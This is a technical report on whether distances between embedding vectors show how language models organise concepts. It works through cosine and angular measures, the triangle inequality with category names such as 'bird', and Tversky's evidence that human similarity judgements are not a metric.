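# Whether distances between embeddings show how a model organises its concepts

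## What it means to read a model's concepts from distances

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a text, an image or a concept. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the distance between any two points in that space can be measured. Researchers who want to know how a model organises its concepts often start from those distances. If the vectors for "robin" and "sparrow" are close together, they infer that the model treats robins and sparrows as alike. This inference, which this report calls the distance reading, is older than today's models. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, quote a version that Hinrich Schütze published in 1993: "semantically related words are close, unrelated words are distant".

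### Where the vectors come from

The simplest vector for a word is a row of counts recording how often every other word appears within, say, four words of it in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show part of such a table for Wikipedia in *Speech and Language Processing*. The row for "cherry" has a count of 442 for "pie" and 2 for "computer". The row for "digital" has 5 and 1,670, and the row for "information" has 5 and 3,325. The rows for "digital" and "information" therefore resemble each other more than either resembles the row for "cherry", roughly as a representation of meaning should.

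Reading a model's concepts from distances assumes the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Harris and Firth proposed it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near garlic, rice and salty sauces, where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, will correctly guess that it's a leafy green.

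Rows of counts are very long, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described a way to learn word vectors from very large collections of text with little computation, and the software package word2vec grew out of that work. Its vectors are short, with between 50 and 1,000 numbers.

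Word2vec's skip-gram method gives every word two vectors, a target vector $w$ and a context vector $c$, both random at first. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability that one word appears near another, $P = 1/(1+e^{-c\cdot w})$, which rises with the dot product $c \cdot w$. If the text contains "apricot jam", one training step moves the target vector of "apricot" slightly towards the context vector of "jam", by $\eta(1-P)\,c$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The same step picks a few random words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and moves the target vector of "apricot" away from the context vector of each by $\eta P\,c$. It also adjusts the context vectors in the same way. Once the classifier predicts well, the researcher stops using it and keeps the vectors.

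If "robin" and "penguin" end up near each other, it's because this procedure repeatedly moves both towards the same context vectors, those of "egg", "beak" and "nest". It never compares the two words with each other. It presumably moves "robin" more towards "garden" and "worm", and "penguin" more towards "ice" and "colony".

Word2vec and a similar method called GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word the same vector wherever it occurs. Large language models also have a table of static embeddings at their input, with one vector for each token (a word or a fragment of one). According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, these vectors have 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3.

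A language model then recomputes each vector at every layer, mixing in information from the surrounding text. The resulting vectors, called hidden states, are contextual embeddings. "Mouse" in a sentence about cheese and "mouse" in a sentence about a cursor start from the same row of the table but end up with different vectors. Training again favours similar vectors for words in similar surroundings, because the task is to predict the next word. In an example from Quanta Magazine, "dog" and "cat" both fit a sentence about hiring a pet sitter to feed one's ____, but "chair" doesn't.

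Other models give a single vector to a whole passage (text encoders) or a picture (image encoders). Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, use a text encoder to turn posts from 28 Reddit communities into vectors of 1,024 numbers. To get a vector for a whole category, researchers usually average the vectors of its members. Zhu and colleagues average the posts in each community, and *Lexical Consensus* (2026) represents each visual category by its centroid, the average of its image embeddings.

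Concepts can also be directions inside a model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) splits each hidden state of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, into a weighted sum of a few directions out of millions. One of these directions, which the paper calls features, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each feature is a vector, so it lies nearer to some features than to others.

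### Measures of closeness

In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, "bird" is (8, 6), "robin" is (3, 4) and "penguin" is (3, 1). There are at least five common ways to measure how close "bird" is to "robin".

*Euclidean distance* is what a ruler would give, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$. For "bird" and "robin" that is $\sqrt{5^2+2^2}=\sqrt{29}\approx 5.39$.

The *dot product*, $x\cdot y=\sum_i x_i y_i$, measures similarity rather than distance. It is high when both vectors have large entries in the same places. For "robin" and "bird" it is $8\cdot 3+6\cdot 4=48$. The dot product of "robin" with itself is only 25, so by this measure "robin" is more similar to "bird" than to itself. This happens because the dot product favours long vectors. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in tables of counts the frequent words have longer vectors, so the raw dot product gives them higher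 scores.

*Cosine similarity* removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The vectors for "bird" and "robin" have lengths 10 and 5 and a dot product of 48, so their cosine similarity is $48/50=0.96$. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity is by far the most common measure for word vectors.

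*Cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine similarity, here 0.04. *Angular distance* is the angle itself, $\arccos 0.96\approx 16.3°$.

Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for a distance $d$ that obeys three rules:

1. $d(x,y)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $x$ and $y$ are the same point.
2. $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$. The distance is symmetric.
3. $d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$. Going from $x$ to $z$ by way of $y$ is never shorter than going directly. This is the triangle inequality.

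Euclidean distance meets all three conditions for a metric. Angular distance does too, if vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), count as the same point. Cosine distance, despite its name, is not a metric.

The choice among these measures can matter a good deal, as the other two pairs show.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|
| bird, robin | 5.39 | 16.3° |
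| bird, penguin | 7.07 | 18.4° |
| robin, penguin | 3.00 | 34.7° |

By angle, "bird" sits between the other two, fairly near to both, while "robin" and "penguin" are the pair furthest apart. By the ruler, "robin" and "penguin" are the closest pair and "bird" is off by itself, because its vector is so much longer. (If one first rescales every vector to length 1, the two measures agree on the order, since the squared Euclidean distance then equals twice the cosine distance.)

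The coordinates are made up, but anyone who reads embeddings should expect to find concepts arranged by angle in this way. "Bird" names a category that includes robins and penguins. There is some reason for both to be near "bird", but they don't have much to do with each other.

### What researchers use the distances for

The most basic way to find out what a vector stands for is to list its nearest neighbours, the words in the vocabulary with the highest cosine similarity to it. Jurafsky and Martin report that in one set of GloVe vectors, the words nearest to "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus" (most of the unfamiliar ones are names of frog groups). The same method can label a vector that has no word attached, such as a direction in a model's hidden states. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) requires that embeddings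 used as measuring instruments in social science allow an arbitrary vector to be traced back to readable text, for example through its nearest neighbours.

Clustering sorts vectors into groups by their distances, often as a tree in which "wrist" joins "ankle" before either joins "Chicago". It can also group relations between concepts. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) takes the difference between every pair of vectors and clusters these differences to try to group pairs that share a relation, such as a country and its capital.

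Methods such as t-SNE map embeddings so that people can look at them. They reduce a few hundred dimensions to two and are designed to keep nearby points close together. In the resulting scatter plot, "sweet" is surrounded by "honey", "candy" and "chocolate".

Distances also let researchers compare a model with people. They usually do this with representational similarity analysis, which correlates a table of the model's distances between all pairs of items with a table based on human or expert judgements of the same items. Zhu and colleagues apply this to their Reddit communities. Their model table contains cosine distances between communities, and their expert table records how much the symptoms associated with each community overlap. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) makes part of its comparison item by item, using the cosine distance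 between a human embedding and a model embedding of the same thing. Some researchers also use embeddings to compare people with each other. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), participants wrote definitions of nine concepts, and the cosine similarity between the embedded definitions was used to measure how far the participants shared a concept.

### The argument behind the distance reading

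All these uses lean on the same argument, which people seldom write out. It has five premises:

1. Each concept has one vector in the model.
2. The space of those vectors has one correct distance.
3. That distance is able to hold the relations that researchers want to read from it, including those between members and a category name.
4. The distance matches those relations in fact.
5. The model's behaviour depends on the distance.

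Grant all five, and a short distance between "robin" and "bird" does tell us that the model treats the two as alike, in a sense that will show in what it does. But any one of them can fail while the others hold, so evidence for one doesn't settle the rest. (There's one qualification. A distance that can't hold some relation can't match it either, so in that case premise 4 can be true only of the relations that remain.)

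"Penguin" can mean a bird or a publisher, and "robin" can mean a bird or a first name. A static vector blends such senses in the proportions found in the training text. A language model keeps them apart, but it produces a different vector for the word in every sentence and at every layer, and Plisiecki asks which layer a researcher should measure and on what grounds. For "bird", the researcher must also choose between the vector of the word and the average of the vectors of all the birds. Karlgren and Kanerva warn against assuming that an average means anything. They suggest that the average of "coffee", "tea" and "cocoa" may do for hot drinks, but that averaging words for drinking, mugs and cinnamon buns is probably a bad way to represent *fika*, the Swedish coffee break. Distances can be computed from any of these candidate vectors, so the researcher still has to decide which one represents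 the concept.

Each word in the toy example above has exactly one vector, but whether "robin" and "penguin" are the closest pair or the furthest apart still depends on whether the researcher measures straight-line distance or angle. If nothing in the model favours one measure over the other, there is no correct answer for the researcher to find.

A distance metric is symmetric, but the relation "is a kind of" is not, since a robin is a bird but a bird need not be a robin. The distance between "robin" and "bird" therefore doesn't show which is the category. It also doesn't show what kind of closeness it reflects. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish similarity from relatedness, using the example of coffee and a cup, which share practically no features but are still related. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) rates ten mathematical frameworks on thirteen things that minds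 and machines do with concepts. In her assessment, geometry is naturally suited to judging similarity, sorting things into categories and telling close concepts apart, but it needs something added to support inference, such as concluding that a particular zebra eats plants because zebras do.

Even if distances can represent a relation, a given model's distances may not. A model could record that penguins are birds by putting "penguin" near "bird", but it might instead put "penguin" among the seals and icebergs. Checking this requires a reference from outside the model and some care in deciding what counts as a match. Zhu and colleagues note that an embedding space might separate Reddit communities cleanly by their jargon and style but miss the overlap in symptoms that an expert would look for. For a similar reason, the checks in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* have two levels of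 difficulty. Definitions of one concept should be more similar to each other than to definitions of concepts from another domain and, at the harder level, than to definitions of other concepts from the same domain.

Last, the distance has to affect what the model does. There is some reason to expect this, since a classifier trained on text about horses can handle the word "donkey" the first time it appears if the two words have similar vectors. But a researcher can compute a distance between any two vectors, whether or not later layers use it. Templeton and colleagues distinguish two claims about a feature: that the concept is present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activity changes the model's output in a relevant way. A list of neighbours can't establish the second claim, which requires an intervention. Even when the output does depend on the distances,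 they may group concepts badly. A model that placed "penguin" near the seals, and whose output reflected that, would make mistakes about penguins.

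## The triangle inequality in vector spaces, and how a category name can seem to break it

In the earlier example of invented vectors for "bird", "robin" and "penguin", the angles from "bird" to the other two are 16.3° and 18.4°. These add up to exactly the 34.7° between "robin" and "penguin", so the triangle inequality holds as an equality. The same vectors violate the inequality under cosine distance, because the two short sides, 0.040 and 0.051, add up to only 0.091, while the long side is 0.178.

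This failure of the triangle inequality comes from the distance measure. It doesn't show that "bird" is too general for any ordinary space to represent.

### Why fixed points can't break it

For Euclidean distance the triangle inequality is a theorem with a short proof. Write $p=x-y$ and $q=y-z$, so that $x-z=p+q$. Then

$$\|p+q\|^2=\|p\|^2+\|q\|^2+2\,p\cdot q .$$

The dot product $p\cdot q$ equals $\|p\|\,\|q\|$ times a cosine, so it is at most $\|p\|\,\|q\|$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $(\|p\|+\|q\|)^2$, and taking square roots gives the inequality. The proof doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on where the vectors came from.

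For angles, van Dongen and Enright (2012) point out in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* that any three vectors fit into three-dimensional space, however many coordinates they have. By Euclid's proposition XI.20, where three flat angles meet at a corner in that space, any two of them add up to more than the third. If the three vectors lie in one plane, as in the bird example, two of the angles can also add up to exactly the third.

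So a researcher who asks whether word2vec obeys the triangle inequality by Euclidean or angular distance already has the answer, just as with three towns on a map. Different training text or a bigger network can't change it. Leaving aside bugs and rounding errors, a reported violation has one of four sources:

1. The measure isn't a metric.
2. A word's vector changes from one pair to the next, so that there are more than three points.
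3. A cut-off for "similar" has taken the place of a distance.
4. The violation is in human judgements, and the vectors fail to fit them.

### Cosine distance is a squared distance

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, shows what is wrong with cosine distance by expanding the Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1:

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y=2-2\cos\theta .$$

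Cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, is therefore half the *squared* Euclidean distance between the rescaled vectors. Squared distances can break the triangle inequality even on a straight line. In Schubert's example of the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are each 1, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than their sum.

The same thing happens with directions, for example with three unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 30° and 60°. The cosine of 30° is 0.866, so each neighbouring pair has a cosine distance of 0.134. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so the outer pair has a cosine distance of 0.5. The distances through the middle vector add up to 0.134 + 0.134 = 0.268, about half the direct distance.

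For small angles $1-\cos\theta$ is close to $\theta^2/2$ (with $\theta$ in radians), so doubling an angle roughly quadruples the cosine distance. Van Dongen and Enright prove more generally that a function of the angle that starts at 0, rises and at first curves upwards breaks the triangle inequality for some vectors, while one that starts at 0, rises and curves downwards all the way preserves it. The straight-line distance between the unit vectors, $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, curves downwards all the way and so preserves the inequality.

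Cosine distance, the angle and the straight-line distance between unit vectors all rank pairs in the same order, so switching between them does not change any list of nearest neighbours. Switching can, however, create or remove a violation of the triangle inequality.

Cook, in *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality*, found a less tidy counterexample by using a script to generate random points on a sphere. The two short cosine distances were 0.0849 and 0.1437, and the long one was 0.3562. The corresponding angles, about 23.8°, 31.1° and 49.9°, do satisfy the inequality.

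Whether a "cosine distance" obeys the triangle inequality depends on its formula, so it helps to check which one a source uses. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016), a paper on searching metric spaces, warns that the term has no single meaning, since some authors use it for the angle, which is a metric and so obeys the inequality.

Measures that compare whole networks can also violate the triangle inequality. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) tested a non-metric dissimilarity on a large collection of trained networks and found violations in 10,128 of 100,000 random samples. The paper's own measures are metrics, so they satisfy the inequality for any networks.

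### When the middle point breaks it

Call the three unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $b$ in the middle, and join their tips to make a flat triangle. If $\beta$ is the angle of that triangle at $b$, the law of cosines gives

$$\|a-c\|^2=\|a-b\|^2+\|b-c\|^2-2\,\|a-b\|\,\|b-c\|\cos\beta .$$

Halving every term turns the squared lengths into cosine distances. The direct distance is then longer than the detour exactly when $\cos\beta$ is negative, that is, when the angle at the middle point is obtuse. For the directions at 0°, 30° and 60°, that angle is 150°.

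A version in cosines is easier to use. The angle at $b$ is obtuse when $(a-b)\cdot(c-b)$ is negative, and multiplying this out gives

$$a\cdot b+b\cdot c>1+a\cdot c .$$

Three unrelated words whose vectors are all at right angles to each other fall far short of this condition, because 0 + 0 is less than 1. The tips of their vectors form an equilateral triangle, with 60° at every corner. To meet the condition, the middle word has to be much closer to both of the others than they are to each other. If "robin" and "penguin" had a cosine of 0.2, "bird" would need an average cosine of more than 0.6 with them.

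### A category name at the mean of its members

A category name is an obvious candidate for such a middle word. The following calculation uses an idealised category and is not a published result.

Let a category have $n$ members, each a unit vector, and let every two of them have the same cosine $r$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Put the category name at their mean, $m$. The dot product of any member with the mean is

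$$s=\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n},$$

because the member has a dot product of 1 with itself and $r$ with each of the other $n-1$. The squared length of the mean is the average of its dot products with the members, so it is also $s$. The cosine between the name and a member is therefore

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}} .$$

By the condition above, two members and their category name break the inequality when $2\sqrt{s}>1+r$. Squaring both sides gives $4s>(1+r)^2$. Since $s=r+(1-r)/n$, this becomes

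$$\frac{4(1-r)}{n}>(1+r)^2-4r=(1-r)^2,$$

and so

$$n<\frac{4}{1-r}.$$

With $r=0.5$, the limit is 8 members. With five members, the name has a cosine of 0.775 with each, so the distance between two members is 0.45 through the name but 0.50 directly, and the inequality fails. With twenty members, the cosine is 0.725, the distance through the name is 0.55, and the inequality holds. With exactly eight members, both distances are 0.50.

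| Cosine between members | Cosine distance breaks the inequality when there are |
|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 4 members |
| 0.2 | fewer than 5 |
| 0.5 | fewer than 8 |
| 0.8 | fewer than 20 |
| 0.9 | fewer than 40 |

In the table, the tight categories keep breaking the inequality as they grow, although the story about robins and penguins suggests that trouble comes from categories whose members have little in common. The result also depends on how many birds the researcher happened to list. The inequality fails with five birds and holds with twenty, even though the members are exactly as far apart in both lists.

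This happens because each new member moves the mean a little further from each existing member. With $r=0.5$, the cosine between name and member falls towards $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.707$ as the category grows, and at that value the detour has a length of 0.59.

The cosine between real members varies from pair to pair, but part of the result still holds. If $r$ is the *average* cosine between different members, the same algebra applies to the average detour and the average direct distance. If $r$ is below the limit, at least one pair of members must break the inequality. If it is above the limit, the inequality holds for the averages, though an unusually distant pair may still break it.

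None of these violations appears if the researcher measures angles instead. In the five-member category the name is 39.2° from each member, and the members are 60° apart. (For many members at once, Euclidean geometry does set a stricter limit than the triangle inequality on how close the name can come to all of them.)

Whether the calculation applies to a real model depends on where the category name's vector lies. It applies by construction when a researcher uses the average of the members' rescaled vectors as the category's vector. *Centroid analysis* similarly estimates a concept's vector by averaging the vectors of the words people give in response to that concept.

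The vector for a category's name may not be the mean of its members' vectors. Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, writes that word2vec's vectors for category names "usually (though not necessarily)" serve as centroids of their categories. As an example, he lists the nearest neighbours of "vegetable", which include tomato, potato, broccoli and kale, but also mango, which fits less well. Such a list shows that the name is near many of the category's members, but not that it is at their mean.

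Some evidence suggests that category names are usually too far from their members to cause a violation. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) measure how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. They find that this falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of". Word2vec's vectors depend on such statistics, so Nava and Wyart use a fitted curve, $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, to predict the dot product between the embeddings of words $d$ steps apart.

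Dividing the curve by its value at zero steps turns it into cosines. A category name and its member, one step apart, have a cosine of about 0.29. Two members of the same category, two steps apart, have a cosine of about 0.08. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so the distance from one member to the other through the category name is about 1.42, and the direct distance is about 0.92. Cosine distance therefore easily satisfies the inequality here.

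No exponential curve of this kind could break the triangle inequality. If one step gives a cosine of $q$, two steps give $q^2$, and a violation would need $2q>1+q^2$, that is, $(1-q)^2<0$, which is impossible. The idealised category approaches the same cosines as its membership grows without limit, with $r=q^2$ between members and $\sqrt{r}=q$ between a member and the name. The curve describes averages, so particular triples of words may still break the inequality.

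### A word whose vector moves

The theorem is about three points. A contextual model can quietly supply four or more.

Suppose a researcher measures "rat" against "mouse" in a sentence about cheese and finds an angle of 20°. In a sentence about computers, "mouse" and "keyboard" are 25° apart. "Rat" and "keyboard" are 80° apart. If "mouse" were one point, the last angle could be no more than 45°. But the model has computed two vectors for "mouse", and the correct inequality has to include the angle between them:

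$$80^\circ\le 20^\circ+(\text{angle between the two vectors for "mouse"})+25^\circ .$$

So the two vectors for "mouse" must be at least 35° apart. If the vectors for "rat" and "keyboard" also changed between measurements, the three words' vectors must have moved by at least 35° in total. The triangle inequality still holds, and the apparent violation measures the effect of context.

Static embeddings have one vector per word, so they can't seem to break the triangle inequality in this way. The problem arises in studies such as *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, in which Rodriguez and Merlo (2020) put each pair of words into its own sentences before taking the vectors from the language model BERT, so a word's vector can differ from one pair to the next. To test three fixed points, a researcher has to compute each word's vector once and use it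 in both comparisons.

### "Similar" is not a distance

*Similarity Field Theory* (Ng, 2025) gives the example of a lion, a domestic cat and a household pet. The lion is similar to the cat, since both are felids, and the cat is similar to the household pet, but the lion is much less similar to the household pet. Ng takes this as a departure from the triangle inequality.

Two similar pairs and one dissimilar pair need not violate the triangle inequality. If the similar pairs are each at an angle of 40° (a cosine of 0.77) and the dissimilar pair is at 80° (a cosine of 0.17), the inequality holds, with both sides equal to 80°. The pairs do violate *transitivity*, the rule that if A is similar to B and B is similar to C, then A is similar to C. Transitivity concerns a yes-or-no relation, and getting one from distances requires choosing a cut-off. For example, if three towns lie at 0, 8 and 16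 km along a straight road and "near" means within 10 km, the middle town is near both of the others, but they aren't near each other, even though the distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

Cook explains the mathematics correctly but then makes the same mistake. He suggests that breaking the inequality might be "a feature rather than a bug" of cosine similarity, because a lion is similar to a king and to a house cat, though a king isn't similar to a house cat. This example is a reason to want a relation that isn't transitive, and angles provide one without breaking the inequality.

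How much do two high similarities guarantee about the third? The triangle inequality for angles says that the angle between $x$ and $y$ is at most the sum of their angles to $z$. Schubert rewrites this in cosines:

$$\cos(x,y)\ \ge\ \cos(x,z)\cos(z,y)-\sqrt{\bigl(1-\cos^2(x,z)\bigr)\bigl(1-\cos^2(z,y)\bigr)} .$$

This is the tightest lower bound that the two known cosines allow. Schubert wanted it for search engines, which can skip a candidate without comparing it to the query if a bound already rules it out. When both known cosines equal $k$, the formula shrinks to $2k^2-1$, and it turns out to be very weak:

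| Both known cosines | Lowest possible third cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |

(Schubert's text gives the bound as 0 when both cosines are 0.5. The formula gives −0.5, and only that value agrees with the gap of 0.5 between this bound and a looser one that the paper reports for the same case.)

If "robin" and "penguin" each have a cosine of 0.8 with "bird", their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.28. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with "bird", they can be at right angles or very slightly beyond, and so unrelated. Vectors of word counts have no negative entries, so their cosines can't fall below 0, and two cosines of 0.7 guarantee nothing about the third. Two words similar to the same word are guaranteed to be similar to each other only when the cosines are close to 1.

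The upper bound has a plus sign in front of the square root. When the two known cosines are equal, this bound is 1, so it excludes nothing. In the values from Nava and Wyart's curve, each member has a cosine of 0.29 with the name, so the cosine between two members can be anything from −0.83 to 1.

### Human judgements that the points can't fit

Sometimes a researcher wants vectors that reproduce human judgements, but those judgements break the inequality. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) describes such a case in an experiment on analogies. People accept that nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and that mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but not that nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole.

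Suppose that people's judgements, converted to distances, came out as 1, 1 and 4. No three fixed points have those distances. The closest that Euclidean points can get, by total squared error, is 1.67, 1.67 and 3.33, in a straight line. The model's distances therefore obey the inequality, but each differs from the human figure by 0.67. To detect the conflict, a researcher has to compare the model's distances with the human figures, because the model's distances alone will contain no violations.

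Engineers have run into the same problem with the paths of moving objects. Several standard measures of how much two paths differ aren't metrics, and *Towards Robust Trajectory Embedding for Similarity Computation* (2025) identifies triples of paths for which those measures violate the triangle inequality. Models that represent each path as a vector and use Euclidean distance can't reproduce the target values for these triples, which makes them less accurate. The paper replaces Euclidean distance with one that doesn't have to satisfy the inequality.

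### What a pass or a failure says about a model

Distances between fixed vectors always satisfy the triangle inequality under a metric, even when the embeddings are random numbers. Satisfying it therefore gives no information about the model, including whether the model has organised its concepts sensibly.

A failure under cosine distance shows only that the middle word is close enough to the other two for the angle at it to be obtuse. The three cosines already show this, and by how much. If the middle word is a category vector made by averaging, the failure may only reflect that few members were averaged.

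Ordinary points can be arranged with "robin" and "penguin" both near "bird" but far from each other, as the angles between the toy vectors show. A failure of the triangle inequality therefore doesn't show that distances can't represent these relations, and this arrangement is not a reason to reject the distance reading.

With human similarity judgements, by contrast, a failure of the triangle inequality could count against representing concepts as fixed points with a metric between them. But whether the inequality fails depends on how the researcher turned judgements into distances. If one side of a triangle is strictly the longest, raising all three distances to a high enough power will break the inequality, and adding a large enough constant to all three will restore it. Neither change alters the order of the pairs, so knowing which pairs people find more alike isn't enough. A researcher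 also needs a reason for choosing one numerical scale over another, or evidence from human judgements that doesn't depend on the scale.

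## Human similarity judgements and the place of category names

Psychologists faced this problem of scale long before word embeddings existed. By the 1970s most of them analysed similarity by representing objects as points, using the distance between two points to show how different people found the objects. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that this approach may work for colours and tones but is poorly suited to things such as faces, countries and personalities.

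### Evidence that similarity is not a distance

A distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky noticed that similarity judgements often aren't. People say an ellipse is like a circle, or a son resembles his father, but rarely the reverse. Of the 69 Israeli students he asked, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea".

That might be only a habit of speech, so he also collected ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second, but the effect was small. Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* reports an average difference of 0.42 of a point, and for a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, ratings were higher when the more prominent country came first.

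An experiment with letters showed a larger effect. People saw two block letters for about a millisecond each and pressed a key to show whether the two were identical. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

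Tversky and Gati's chapter also reports a result that is hard to explain with any single distance, symmetric or not. They made 20 sets of two pairs of countries, one pair well known to the students and one less so. Thirty students picked the more similar pair in each set, and another thirty picked the more different pair. If both groups were using the same distances, the percentages choosing a given pair should add up to about 100. For the well-known pairs, the sum averaged 113.5. West and East Germany, set against Ceylon and Nepal, got 66.7% of the votes for "more similar" and 70.0% for "more different".

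Tversky's 1977 paper had only an example against the triangle inequality, based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all. Tversky was careful not to claim too much from this, and called the triangle inequality only "hardly compelling", whereas he called symmetry "apparently false".

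### The contrast model

In place of points, Tversky proposed sets of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of objects $a$ and $b$, then the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

The first term increases the similarity for features that the objects share, and the other two reduce it for features that only $a$ has and those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and the non-negative weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. Tversky called this the contrast model.

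Here is an invented example:

| Concept | Features |
|---|---|
| bird | feathers, beak, wings, lays eggs, flies |
| robin | feathers, beak, wings, lays eggs, flies, sings, red breast |
| penguin | feathers, beak, wings, lays eggs, swims, black and white, lives in the cold |

Let $f$ count features, with $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$. "Robin" and "bird" share five features, and "robin" has two that "bird" lacks, so their similarity is $5-1=4$. "Penguin" and "bird" share four features. "Penguin" has three that "bird" lacks, and "bird" has one that "penguin" lacks (flying), so their similarity is $4-2=2$. "Robin" and "penguin" share four features and each has three that the other lacks, so their similarity is $4-3=1$. The category name is more similar to each member than the members are to each other, mostly because it has few features of its own.

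To get asymmetry, Tversky assumed that people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the thing they compare it with, so $\alpha>\beta$. A toy train is then quite similar to a real train, because the real train has most of the toy's features, but a real train is less similar to a toy train. With $\alpha=0.75$ and $\beta=0.25$, the similarity of "bird" to "robin" is 4.5, and that of "robin" to "bird" is 3.5. As long as every feature of "bird" is also a feature of "robin", no choice of $f$ with $\alpha>\beta$ can reverse this order, though some readers may expect the opposite.

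To apply the model, researchers need a list of each object's features. In one study, 40 people listed the features of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features the two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had.

The contrast model can sometimes be expressed as distances between points. With $\theta=0$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, it counts the features that two objects don't share. In the example, the count is 2 for "robin" and "bird", 4 for "penguin" and "bird", and 6 for "robin" and "penguin". This count is a metric. One can get the same numbers by giving each feature a coordinate, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and adding up the absolute differences between the two objects. The contrast model goes beyond such a distance when it counts shared features towards similarity or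 gives unequal weights to the two objects' distinctive features.

### Why ratings alone can't settle it

Whether the scores of 4, 2 and 1 break the triangle inequality depends on the number they are subtracted from to get dissimilarities. Subtracting them from 4.5 gives 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which break it, while subtracting them from 10 gives 6, 8 and 9, which don't.

Real ratings have the same problem. Aerts, Kitto and Sitbon (2011), in *Similarity Metrics within a Point Of View*, take examples from a data set in which people rated, from 0 to 100, how much one word brings another to mind. These ratings measure association rather than similarity, and Aerts and colleagues average the two directions. "Night" and "day" score 86.3, "day" and "year" 62.8, and "night" and "year" 11.6. Subtracting from 100 gives dissimilarities of 13.7, 37.2 and 88.4. The first two sum to only 50.9, which violates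 the triangle inequality. Adding $88.4-50.9=37.5$ to all three removes the violation, because the sum of the two smaller dissimilarities gains the constant twice and the largest gains it only once.

A rating scale has no fixed zero point, so this is allowed. But 37.5 is nearly three times the dissimilarity between "night" and "day" that it is supposed to correct, which makes the inequality look less plausible here without refuting it.

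Tversky and Gati got round this in *Similarity, Separability, and the Triangle Inequality* (1982) by adding assumptions about dimensions. Suppose people compare circles that vary in size and shade. One route from a small pale circle to a large dark one, the corner route, goes through a large pale circle, which matches the first in shade and the last in size. Another, the centre route, goes through a medium-sized grey circle.

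If differences along one dimension add up, so that small to large is small to medium plus medium to large whatever the shade, then the corner route has length $(x_1+x_2)+(y_1+y_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two steps in size and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two steps in shade. By the triangle inequality, the first leg of the centre route is at most $x_1+y_1$, since one could change the size first and then the shade. The second leg is likewise at most $x_2+y_2$. So the centre route can't be longer than the corner route, a condition that Tversky and Gati called the corner inequality.

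If both legs of the corner route are shorter than both legs of the centre route, at least one of these assumptions is false. A researcher can check this using only the order of the four dissimilarities, which stays the same when a constant is added to all of them.

Tversky and Gati applied the test to objects with separable attributes, which people can attend to one at a time, and found systematic violations. People gave extra weight to an exact match on an attribute. For example, two circles of the same shade but very different sizes seem more alike than two that differ moderately in both shade and size. Tversky and Gati concluded, in a passage that Aerts and colleagues quote, that the triangle inequality and some related properties "cannot always be accepted as valid principles of psychological similarity".

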